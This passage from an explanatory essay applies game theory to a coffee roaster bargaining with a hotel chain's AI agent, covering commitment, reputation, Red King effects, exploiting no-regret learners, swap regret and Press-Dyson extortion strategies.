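| **Chain pays on time** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Chain pays late** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they dealt only once, the chain would pay late, she would send cheap beans, and both would get 1. In repeated dealings she could follow a machine with three states, invented here for illustration:

| State | She sends | If the chain pays on time | If the chain pays late |
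|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | good beans | go to Greedy | go to Penalty |
| Greedy | cheap beans | go to Fair | stay in Greedy |
| Penalty | cheap beans | go to Greedy | stay in Penalty |

If the chain always pays on time, it gets 3 one month and 0 the next, an average of 1.5. If it pays late when the roaster sends good beans, it gets 4 that month, but then it has to pay on time through two months of cheap beans before she sends good ones again, which brings its average to 1.33. If it always pays late, it averages 1. So the chain's best response is to pay on time every month, which gives the roaster an average of 3.5.

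If they cheated each other, they would get 1 each. Compared with that, she gains 2.5 and the chain gains 0.5. Game theorists call this extortion. With a longer machine, she could send cheap beans in almost two months out of three. She would then average almost 3.67, and the chain would average barely more than 1.

### When there is nothing to gain jointly

The result reverses in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player can then push any automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most its owner could guarantee against an opponent who foresees every move.

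In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who has learned how the machine plays knows what it will show next and wins every round. Fortnow and Whang found that this learning is also fairly fast, because the machine cannot reward or punish the learner along the way.

A moderately more capable opponent is less of a danger. Ben-Porath studied repeated zero-sum games in which both players use automata, which they can choose at random. As the automata grow, the player with the smaller one still gets about as much per round as in a single round between two perfect players, unless the other's automaton is exponentially larger.

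Seeman proved the related result that in a game with a fixed total payoff, improving a player's own payoffs never lowers what that player gets in equilibrium, so weakness is no advantage in such a game. Haggling over a price is not a game of this kind. Each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, but both lose if they fail to agree, and a commitment works by making the other side responsible for avoiding that loss.

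### Who is bound, and who knows it

Learning the roaster's machine is the chain's best strategy only if she has already chosen that machine. If the chain had first committed to paying on time until she sent cheap beans, and to paying late forever after that, she would do best by sending good beans every month. Both would then get 3, and the chain would have doubled its payoff by refusing to adapt to her. According to a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a sufficiently harsh and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. A stronger party that can arrange such a penalty for itself is therefore protected from the tyranny of the weak.

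Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, because the other side can only accept or walk away. But if the two bargain by letter, both may sign such offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side cannot deter it by committing first.

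The other side also has to find out about the commitment in time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that works like a combination lock, defecting until the other player happens to make a secret sequence of moves. If the machine has 21 states, a learner may need more than a million rounds to find the sequence. A weaker party that wants others to adapt to it should therefore choose a rule that is easy to discover, or announce its rule and stick to it.

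A weaker party may find it hard to stick to its commitment. As Monte (2007) observes in *Reputation and Bounded Memory in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, standard automata follow rules chosen at the start and never reconsider. A forgetful person who decides afresh each month has the same poor memory but no such commitment. In Seeman's game, a player who could factor after all would give in on learning that the other was going to refuse, since a payoff of 1 is better than −10. Limited ability helps only when it prevents the party from giving in. Being slow to change can have a similar effect.

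### Reputation as a substitute

A party that can't bind itself may still get others to treat it as bound. Fudenberg and Levine, in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays only once, knows what happened before, and thinks there is a small chance that the long-lived player is a stubborn type who always takes the same action. If the long-lived player is patient enough, she gets at least nearly as much in every equilibrium as if she had committed to that action.

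With Seeman's payoffs, an opponent refuses to factor only if they think the chance that the long-lived player will also refuse is 2/13 or less. A stubborn player would certainly refuse, so when she does refuse, the chance that she is stubborn rises at least 6.5-fold by Bayes' rule. If that chance starts at one in a thousand, three rounds in which both refuse bring it to at least 27%, and every opponent gives in from then on. She loses 30 points in those three rounds but still averages at least 2.61 points a round over a hundred rounds, compared with 1 if she always did the factoring herself.

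The roaster and the chain deal with each other repeatedly, though, which gives the chain more reason to hold out. It may hope that she will relent later, or fear that giving in now will bring worse demands. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1993) extended the result to two long-lived players, provided that the one building the reputation is patient enough compared with the other.

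Schmidt's title names a further condition, "conflicting interests", which means that the action one player would most like to commit to must leave the other with no more than they could guarantee themselves anyway. Chicken meets this condition because a player who factors gets 1 whatever the other does. An opponent who gives in can't do worse later, so they have reason to hold out only if they hope the stubborn-looking player will soon relent, and that hope becomes harder to sustain each time the player doesn't.

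If a reputation of this kind is false, it tends not to last. Monte (2009), in *Learning under Bounded Memory*, cites work by Cripps and colleagues showing that players can profit from a false reputation only in the short run, because their behaviour eventually gives them away. Monte found that for some games this result requires the opponent to have unlimited memory. If the evidence is noisy enough, an opponent with limited memory may never learn anything. That favours the stronger party. The chain's agent, with its complete records, would probably see through the roaster's bluff in time, while she might never see through the agent's.

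### Whether the stronger party can commit better

The chain can do anything the roaster can do with a three-state machine, since a player with unlimited ability can also follow simple rules. Ben-Porath suggests reading the automata as devices that players of unlimited ability use to carry out their strategies. Gilboa and Samet's model gives the weaker player the advantage because it binds only that player. In real bargaining, the stronger party may find it easier to commit.

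Several of Schelling's examples support this. A union that negotiates with many employers can stake its reputation on each deal, since a concession to one would weaken it with the rest, but an employer that deals only with that union can't do the same. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has future claims to think about. Similarly, if the hotel chain buys from hundreds of roasters, it can tell each of them that paying one more would mean paying them all more.

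Delegation may help the chain as well. Schelling describes a buyer's agent who can pay no more than $16,000 because the directors who set that limit can't meet again for months. The chain could similarly give its AI agent a price ceiling and prevent suppliers from reaching anyone who could raise it. The roaster does her own negotiating, so she is plainly free to change her mind.

She can adopt a public rule, such as charging every customer the same price. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, studied the advantage of following one rule of thumb across many different games when opponents may observe it. But this rule costs her more to keep if the chain accounts for most of her business.

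Her real limitations are more convincing because, as Schelling points out, it is easier to prove something true than something false. If she owns one small roasting machine, the chain can see that she can't double her output by Friday. If her software can't process the chain's invoices, somebody at the chain will have to process them. A rich, capable company would have trouble making either claim. But Seeman argues that people sometimes pretend to be less able than they are to get this advantage, and the more often they do, the less others will believe people whose limitations are real.

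So the objection is largely right about commitments that depend on reputation or delegation, but weaker when the commitment is a visible inability to act otherwise. Even an inability that nobody doubts helps only as far as the other side needs the deal. If the chain could average 2 a month with another roaster, it would leave rather than accept 1.5 from the three-state machine. To keep the chain's business, she would have to send good beans at least two months in three, and her own average could be at most 3.33.

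## Why the party that adapts faster often gets less

A party that changes slowly is partly committed, whether or not it means to be, because the other side has to deal with its present behaviour for a while. Slow change can therefore help even a species, although evolutionary biologists had long believed that faster evolution is always an advantage. A parasite and its host, for example, each have to keep evolving just to hold their ground. Biologists call the advantage of speed the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

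Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argued that evolving slowly can be an advantage in a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. Some caterpillars, for instance, feed ants that protect them. Each species gains by giving little and receiving a lot, and the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. They called this the Red King effect and compared slow evolution to having one's hands tied in a negotiation, which is Schelling's argument about commitment applied to species.

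### How speed changes the outcome

*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) explains the mechanism with a simple game between two populations. Suppose a region has many roasters and many hotels. They meet in pairs, one roaster with one hotel, and each can insist on its own terms or give way. The roaster's payoff is listed first.

| | Hotel gives way | Hotel insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Roaster gives way** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
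| **Roaster insists** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are two stable conventions. Either all the roasters insist and all the hotels give way, or the other way round. Each side prefers the convention in which it insists, but would rather give way than get nothing.

In the model, a strategy spreads on one side when it earns more than that side's average, and spreads faster the more it earns. Biologists and economists call this rule the replicator dynamics. If a share q of the hotels insist, a roaster earns 2(1 − q) on average by insisting and 1.5(1 − q) + q by giving way. The two are equal when q is one third, so roasters shift toward giving way when more than a third of hotels insist, and toward insisting when fewer do. The same threshold applies to the hotels.

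Now suppose that every combination of starting shares is equally likely.

| Who insists at the start | Share of starting points | Who ends up insisting |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third of roasters, fewer than a third of hotels | 22% | Roasters |
| Fewer than a third of roasters, more than a third of hotels | 22% | Hotels |
| More than a third of each | 44% | Usually the slower side |
| Fewer than a third of each | 11% | Usually the faster side |

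Speed makes no difference in the first two rows because both sides are already moving toward the same convention. When too many on each side insist, both sides begin to give way. The share who insist usually falls below a third on the faster side first, and from then on the slower side does better by insisting. When too few insist, the faster side is usually the first to take advantage, which helps it, but these starting points are only a quarter as common as those where too many insist.

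In O'Connor's example, which has these payoffs, one population evolves three times as fast as the other. By the model's equations, the faster population reaches its preferred convention from about 44% of starting points, compared with 50% at equal speeds. Evolving even faster would lower that share, but not below 33%, because even an infinitely fast population would get its preferred convention whenever fewer than a third of the slower one insisted at the start.

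Whether faster adaptation hurts or helps depends on the payoffs. If two parties that both gave way got 0.5 each instead of 1.5, insisting would be the better choice until 60% of the other side insisted. The faster side would then usually be the first to insist, and its chances of winning would rise toward 60%. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) notes that Bergstrom and Lachmann's result reverses like this once the payoff for both giving way drops below 1. Making conflict more harmful has the opposite effect. If both sides lost 1 when both insisted, and the other payoffs stayed as in the original game, the threshold would fall from a third to a fifth, and a very fast side would win only 20% of the time.

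Where a species lives can add to the slower side's advantage. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that each species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals may come from places where their own species is selfish. When such individuals meet, both act selfishly, which favours the slower side.

The slower party also has the advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2003) found that a fast-adapting species became highly cooperative while its slowly evolving partner gave little in return.

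### Minorities and majorities

Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, showed that two equally able groups can learn at different speeds just because one is smaller. Members of the small group deal with the larger group all the time, while most members of the larger group seldom meet them. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority faster than the majority learns to deal with it. In many cases the minority ends up with less, an outcome called the cultural Red King effect, even though nobody in the model is prejudiced.

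O'Connor tested the idea with simulated individuals who remember the last few demands they met from each group and choose the best response to them. Two people divide 10 units by each naming a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. In one version, the population had 20 members, who could demand 4.5, 5 or 5.5. As the majority's share of the population grew, the majority more often ended up demanding 5.5 from the minority, until this outcome became nearly certain.

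The sizes of the demands determine what a fast learner learns first. Suppose someone's partners are equally likely to make each of three demands.

| Possible demands | Average from the low demand | Average from 5 | Average from the high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the safe demand, 4, yields the most at the start. The faster side tends to adopt it, and the slower side then learns to ask for 6. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, asking for 8 yields more than asking for 2, so a fast learner has less reason to choose the low demand. O'Connor found that the faster side gains when the low demand is below 3. But this advantage is smaller than the slower side's in the first game, because the two sides usually settle on 5 each.

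Risk aversion can restore the Red King effect. When O'Connor allowed every whole-number demand from 1 to 9, the minority had a slight advantage, but it had a clear disadvantage when everyone was risk-averse. Against partners who demand at random, the best demand is 5 for someone who values every unit equally and 3 for O'Connor's risk-averse bargainers. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, so a poor minority should lose more from learning quickly than a rich one.

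Initial hostility also hurts the faster side. In simulations where 90% of people belonged to the majority and the low demand was 3, the majority ended up demanding 7 about 20% of the time. That figure rose to about 85% when people were much more likely to make a high demand on their first meeting with the other group. The minority adjusted to the aggressive demands before the majority had met enough minority members to do the same. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) also found that majorities gain in high-conflict situations.

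There is some evidence from real people. *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) reports a repeated bargaining game with 112 participants in which members of minority groups earned less, though it describes the result as only suggestive.

Bruner found no cultural Red King effect under the simplest best-response dynamics, in which a fixed share of each group switches to its best response in every period, so both groups adapt at the same rate regardless of size. O'Connor's simulated people also choose best responses, but minority members update their memories of the other group more often than majority members do, so the minority again adapts faster. In these models, being outnumbered harms a group only when it makes the group adapt faster.

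The coffee roaster from the earlier sections is in much the same position as a minority member. Most of her income comes from the hotel chain, so she has to respond to each change in its behaviour. The chain buys only a tiny part of its coffee from her, so its agent can respond to her slowly or not at all.

### Which kind of slowness helps

A species can evolve slowly because its generations are long, its mutations are rare, its population is small, or selection is weak. Veller and colleagues examined these causes separately. Weak selection means that differences in payoff have little effect on who reproduces. The model can also describe imitation among people, where weak selection means that people respond only slightly when another strategy has a higher payoff.

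In antagonistic relationships, where one side's gain is the other's loss, evolving faster by any of these means was an advantage in the long run. The slower side has no agreement to hold out for, and the faster side can keep exploiting the slower side's last move. A roaster dealing with a thief, for example, would gain nothing by changing her locks slowly.

In mutualisms, weak selection contributed most to the Red King effect, while generation time and mutation rate made little or no difference in the long run. Which side gained depended on how long the relationship lasted. The table shows which side gained when the partners differed in selection strength.

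| Payoff when both give way | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Faster side gains | Slower side gains |
| 1.5 | Slower side gains | Faster side gains |

The short run resembles O'Connor's model, where the populations settle into one convention and stay there. In the long run, rare mutations can overturn a convention. When both sides do badly if both give way, a convention usually breaks down because the side that has been giving way begins to insist, even though it does worse at first. A side under weak selection does this more readily, so it escapes bad conventions more often. When both sides do well if both give way, a convention usually breaks down because the favoured side begins to give way. A side under weak selection is then more likely to give up its advantage.

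These long-run effects can be large. In populations of 100, Veller and colleagues increased one side's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16. The ratio of time spent in that side's preferred convention to time spent in the other's rose by 35% when the payoff for both giving way was 1.5, but fell by 30% when that payoff was 0.8.

But with populations of only 50, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. If each generation were one monthly negotiation, reaching it would take at least 83 years, so the short-run results probably matter more to the roaster. Two programs that bargained every minute, however, could reach 1,000 rounds in a day.

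Other changes to the model can also reverse the effect. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that the faster-evolving side may get more when more than two individuals take part in each interaction, even if the slower side gets more in pairs. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found reversals in both directions after adding rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners. The Red King effect is therefore a tendency in certain kinds of bargaining, and a party would need to know its payoffs before relying on the effect.

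### Long memories

The argument so far leaves open whether the more capable party adapts more slowly. The chain's agent might adapt faster because it can process a new offer in seconds. But a capable party also tends to keep better records, which can make its behaviour steadier.

O'Connor connects the Red King effect to a 1993 bargaining model by the economist Peyton Young. In Young's model, members of two groups choose their demands from a sample of past deals and occasionally make mistakes. Young proved that the group with the shorter memory gets less in the outcome that prevails as mistakes become rare.

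Suppose roasters and hotels have settled on 5 each, but a few hotels demand 6 by mistake. A roaster does better by asking for 4 instead of 5 if more than a fifth of the hotels she remembers demanded 6. Two mistakes are enough to make her give in if she remembers five deals, but it takes eleven if she remembers fifty.

When the possible demands are very finely spaced, the outcome in Young's model approaches the one given by Nash's formula, with each side's weight set by the length of its memory. A chain that drew on three times as many past deals as the roaster would have a weight of 3/4, the same weight that gave her 75 a day instead of 90. In Rubinstein's model, unequal weights come from differences in patience, and Young's model adds memory length as a second explanation.

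A party with a longer memory has more information and changes its behaviour less after any one deal. In Young's model, the benefit comes from the second advantage. The chain gains because a few odd demands barely alter its view of what roasters usually accept. It doesn't use its records to discover the roaster's minimum price or predict her next offer.

Young also found that the member with the shortest memory determines how well the whole group does. So one roaster who panics after two bad months could lower the price all the roasters get. Edoardo Gallo, whose work O'Connor also describes, found a similar result for networks. People with few contacts see fewer deals and react more to each one, so poorly connected groups get less. A chain that deals with hundreds of roasters has this advantage over a roaster who deals with one chain.

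### Who updates more often

A company that uses software to judge people faces a related problem, because people change their behaviour to get a better result. If a bank approves loans based on credit scores, for instance, applicants might open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Researchers usually treat the company as the leader, which sets its rule first, and the people as followers. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that which side leads depends on how often each side updates.

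If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can work out which emails get past it, so the filter leads and they follow. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the filter will have adapted to each new kind of email for most of the week it is in use. The spammers then do best by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter adapts, which makes them the leaders.

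Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two sides approach the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium if one updates much more often than the other and the people use no-regret learning. In the long run, a no-regret learner does at least as well as if it had always taken the single action that turned out best.

Some ride-sharing drivers have used this reversal. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who sometimes log off together, which leads the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage. The drivers then log back on to collect the higher fares.

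Both sides can be better off when the people being scored lead. Suppose a bank uses a score to predict how well applicants will repay, and applicants can inflate that score by up to 2 points. If nobody inflated it, the bank would count each point in full. If everyone inflates it by m points, the bank's best rule counts each point as only 1/(1 + m²) of a point, so inflation raises an applicant's predicted repayment by m/(1 + m²).

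If the bank fixes its rule first, any inflation helps the applicants, so they inflate by the full 2 points. The bank foresees this and counts each point as 0.2, and the applicants gain 0.4. If the applicants set their inflation first, they inflate by only 1 point, because more inflation would make the bank trust the score less. The bank then counts each point as 0.5, and the applicants gain 0.5. The bank also benefits, because the part of its prediction loss caused by inflation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

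The bank's formula in this example has no constant term, so it can't subtract the same inflation from everyone's score. But Zrnic and colleagues also proved, for a standard yes-or-no classifier, that neither side does worse when the people lead, and in some cases both do better. In that setting, only the people who deserve a "no" manipulate their data.

But the applicants gain only if they hold back together. One applicant among thousands can't affect the bank's rule, so each would be tempted to inflate by the full 2 points.

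Zrnic and colleagues assume that a platform has the computing power to update more or less often than its users, so it can also choose whether to lead or follow. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, so a platform in pure conflict with its users has no reason to slow down. A platform that would gain by leading can leave its rule in place for longer than its users can wait.

### What slowing down would cost the roaster

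The roaster could adapt more slowly on purpose, by setting her terms once a year or waiting for fifty deals before drawing any conclusion from them. If the chain's agent adjusted every month, it would then have to adapt to terms she had already fixed.

But she might earn nothing until the agent adapted. In the game between roasters and hotels, a roaster who gives way to an insistent hotel gets 1 a month. If she insists as well, she gets 0 until the hotel gives way and 2 a month from then on. Suppose a payoff next month is worth 90% as much to her as one today. Holding out is worthwhile if the hotel gives way within six months, but not if it takes seven. If the figure is 95%, holding out is worthwhile for up to thirteen months. O'Connor's percentages leave out the earnings lost while waiting because they measure only where the two sides end up.

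A slow party also reacts late to real changes. In the earlier example, the local cafés' recovery could raise the roaster's income by 15 a day. If she renegotiated only in January and the cafés recovered in February, she would miss out on that money for the rest of the year. And if the chain were trying to cheat her, it could tell when to do so from a fixed pattern of deliveries and inspections.

The chain can slow down too, probably with less harm to itself, because one missing supplier hardly affects its hotels. The roaster therefore has the best chance when a delay would hurt the chain as much as it hurts her, such as just before a busy season.

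The advantage comes only from being slow to concede, so the roaster can be quick about other things. She can check the cafés' orders every day, improve her roasting every week and still refuse to discuss the chain's payment terms before January.

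## How a stronger player exploits a learner, and which learning rules limit it

However slowly the roaster concedes, she still decides what to do next based on how her earlier choices turned out. If the chain's agent can work out how she does this, it can choose its own moves partly to influence what she learns, which researchers call shaping. How much the agent can gain from shaping depends largely on how she learns, and for some learning rules that gain has a proven limit.

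### Regret and swap regret

To judge a learning rule, researchers compare what the learner earned with what a simple alternative would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Let xₜ be the learner's action in round t, yₜ the opponent's action, and u the learner's payoff. Then

regret = max over a of Σ u(a, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

where the sums run over all T rounds and a is one action played in every round. Regret is therefore how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the action that turned out best. For a no-regret learner, average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

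Swap regret allows a finer correction:

swap regret = max over π of Σ u(π(xₜ), yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

Here π is a rule that gives each action a replacement, possibly the action itself. For example, the roaster might find that she should have delivered on Thursday every time she delivered on Tuesday, but her Friday deliveries were fine. One possible π replaces every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than regret. When swap regret is much larger, a planner may be able to profit.

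### Leading a learner down a path

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) constructs a game in which a planner does this. The coffee labels are only there to make the actions easier to follow. Each week the chain promotes light or dark roast in its hotels. The roaster has to send light beans, dark beans or a blend before she knows which roast the chain will promote. The chain's payoff is listed first, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

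| | She sends light | She sends dark | She sends a blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain promotes light** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Chain promotes dark** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The chain would most like to promote dark roast and receive the blend. But if it committed to promoting dark roast more than half the time, her best response would be dark beans, and the chain would lose 2. If it promoted dark roast half the time or less, the blend would earn it 0 at best, and light beans always earn it 0. So the chain's Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to a fixed strategy, is 0.

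Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 weeks, and each week she sends whatever would have earned her the most in total so far. The chain promotes light roast for 500 weeks and dark roast for the next 500.

| Weeks | Chain promotes | She sends | Chain earns | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Light | Light | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Dark | Light | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Dark | Blend | 900 | 0 |

When the chain switches, light beans have a running total of 50, the blend has 0 and dark beans have −500. Light beans now lose her 1 a week, so after 50 weeks she gives them up for the blend. Dark beans would now earn her 1 a week, but their total is still −450 and doesn't reach 0 until the last week. While she uses the blend, the chain makes 2 a week. It averages 0.9 a week over the whole game, and Deng and colleagues proved that it can get as close to 1 as it likes in a long enough game.

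The roaster ends with a total of 0. She would also have earned 0 by always sending the blend or always sending dark beans, so she has no regret. Her swap regret is 450, because she would have earned 450 more by sending dark beans in the 450 weeks when she sent the blend. She earned no less than she would have if the chain had chosen at random between light and dark each week, but she missed the chance to profit from an opponent that did the same thing for 500 weeks in a row.

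Other learners lose more. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an earlier result about auctions. If a bidder uses a standard no-regret algorithm, the seller can keep changing the auction to capture the full value of everything the bidder wins.

The chain's plan works against any "mean-based" learner, meaning one that nearly always picks an action whose total payoff so far is at or close to the best. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. They add randomness to the roaster's rule because an opponent could cause her a lot of ordinary regret if she always picked the action with the highest total. The chain doesn't need to know which of these algorithms she uses, because if it knows her payoffs, it can keep the same running totals and predict her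 next move.

Deng and colleagues treat these totals as the learner's position on a map. Each of the planner's actions moves the learner in some direction, and the planner looks for the most profitable route. They left open how to compute the best route in general. Planning the route is a use for superior prediction that neither Nash's nor Rubinstein's formula includes, and a planner with more computing power can search more routes.

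### Learning rules that cap the planner

Deng and colleagues also proved that against a learner with no swap regret, the planner's long-run average can't exceed the Stackelberg value.

This follows from grouping the weeks by what the roaster sent. If she has no swap regret, what she sent in each group was close to her best response to the chain's average behaviour in those weeks. The chain could have got the same result by committing to that average as a lottery and letting her respond. No lottery earns the chain more than the Stackelberg value, so no group of weeks does either. In the example, the roaster has swap regret in the weeks she sent the blend, because the chain promoted dark roast in all of them and dark beans were the best response.

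Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the game has a fixed total payoff or the learner has only two actions. Suppose the roaster could send only light or dark beans. She could then revise her record in only three ways: make everything light, make everything dark, or swap the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two revisions. A learner with no regret gains nothing from either of those, so she gains nothing from swapping.

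Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learning rule ever builds up swap regret of R, then in some game a planner can exploit it to earn R/2 more than the Stackelberg value would bring over the same number of rounds. In such a game, the roaster's swap regret of 450 would let a planner earn at least 225 more.

But the roaster may not be in a game like the one Mansour and colleagues constructed. They built the planner's payoffs around the learner's mistakes and gave the planner 2ᴺ actions when the learner has N, so a learner with three actions faces a planner with eight. A roaster with a poor learning rule might deal for years with customers who can't profit from her mistakes. The result matters more to someone who must choose a learning rule before knowing who the other party will be.

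The protection also takes longer to achieve. Mansour and colleagues cite algorithms that, over T rounds with N actions, keep regret to roughly √(T log N) and swap regret to roughly √(TN log N), so average swap regret needs N times as many rounds to fall to the same level. If we ignore constants, a roaster with three actions would need about 110 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.1, and 330 to guarantee the same average swap regret. With monthly deals, that is 9 years and 27 years. These are worst-case guarantees, and she might do well much sooner, but they are of little use to someone who negotiates once a month.

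### Protection without an equal share

The cap is the leader's payoff, which may already be most of the total available. In the ordering game from the first section, the chain's lottery earned it 2.49 and left the roaster with 0.51. She has only two actions, so any no-regret rule gives her all the protection that Deng and colleagues' theorem offers. She still ends up with about 0.51, because the chain only has to run the same lottery every month until she learns to roast weekly.

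Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, without knowing the algorithm, as long as the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions could always replace. The planner starts with the leader's best lottery and shifts it slightly so that the response the planner wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then gives the learner a lower payoff, so a learner with little regret can't choose those responses often. A learner with no swap regret therefore keeps the planner from getting more than the Stackelberg value, but lets the planner get that much, as a follower would.

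Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat a learning rule as a menu of possible long-run outcomes from which the opponent chooses. All rules without swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret rule has that menu plus some extra outcomes. They call a rule Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well against every opponent and clearly better against some. Rules without swap regret are Pareto-optimal. In some games, Multiplicative Weights and similar algorithms are not, so a learner using them could switch to a better rule without doing worse against any opponent.

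Many rules with longer menus also pass the test, and the extra items can be worth offering. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a rule that the other side can manipulate. A roaster who has some idea of what her customers want might therefore accept a little manipulation. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives an efficient way to compute the best no-regret rule for a learner who can assign probabilities to the opponent's possible payoffs.

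Real bargaining also involves private information and several moves in a row, which makes swap regret harder to define. Suppose a buyer knows how much an item is worth to her each day, and the seller doesn't. Mansour and colleagues found games in which a planner can still exploit her even if she runs a separate no-swap-regret rule for each possible value. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, solved this with a measure they call profile swap regret. A learner is safe from manipulation in such games exactly when this measure stays low, and they designed an efficient algorithm that keeps it low. Computing the measure from a finished record is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so the buyer may not be able to find out how exposed she was in the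 past.

When a stronger player faces several learners, it is not enough for each to use a rule that would protect it alone. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace whose owner knows more than any of the sellers. Even if every seller uses a rule without swap regret, the owner may profit by changing its behaviour over time. The sellers could prevent this by basing their choices on shared secret random numbers, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

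Collina and colleagues designed rules that protect the sellers jointly without any shared secret, but the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among themselves each round. Nobody knows a fast way to do that in general, and Collina and colleagues proved that any rules with the same guarantees would be about as hard to run. The sellers who most need this protection may be the least able to do this computation.

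Extra learners can also hurt the leader. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners are rewarded only for matching each other's actions. They can settle on a match that gives the leader a payoff of 0, although another match would be just as good for them and give the leader 1.

### Extortion

A no-regret learner in the prisoner's dilemma soon stops cooperating, because cheating always gives a higher payoff in a single round. This protects the learner from exploitation, since a planner can then get no more than the payoff from mutual cheating, but the learner usually gets no more than that either. Regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed, whereas an opponent in a repeated game may respond to cooperation by cooperating. A learner that takes such responses into account can do better, but it can also be extorted.

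Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that fix the ratio between the two sides' gains. They used the conventional payoffs: 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual cheating and 0 for a cooperator whose partner cheats. An extortioner makes sure that

extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1)

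where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the partner over what both would get from mutual cheating. This holds however the partner plays.

The extortioner only has to remember the last round and cooperate with the right probability. These are Press and Dyson's probabilities for a factor of 3:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
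|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and cheats in the rest. The partner averages 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73, compared with 3 each if both always cooperated. If the partner cooperates at random half the time, the partner gets 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If the partner always cheats, both get 1. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, but each extra point the partner earns by cooperating more gives the extortioner three.

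Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 playing against partners who kept making small changes that raised their own scores. Every partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson found no exceptions, but had no proof that this always happens.

Press and Dyson proved that, against an opponent who remembers only one round, any strategy that uses a longer history gets the same average scores as some strategy that uses only one round. The partner therefore doesn't get the advantage that a long memory gave in Young's bargaining model.

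As the extortion factor rises, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the partner's score approaches 1. A partner who scores only 1 has no reason to cooperate, which limits how much the extortioner can demand. At a factor of 1, both sides gain equally. Tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move, is one strategy that achieves this.

### Refusing to adapt

Suppose the chain is extorting the roaster at a factor of 3. If she stops cooperating, her average monthly payoff drops from 1.91 to 1 and the chain's drops from 3.73 to 1. She loses 0.91 a month and the chain loses 2.73, three times as much, because the chain had been gaining three times as much as she had from cooperation.

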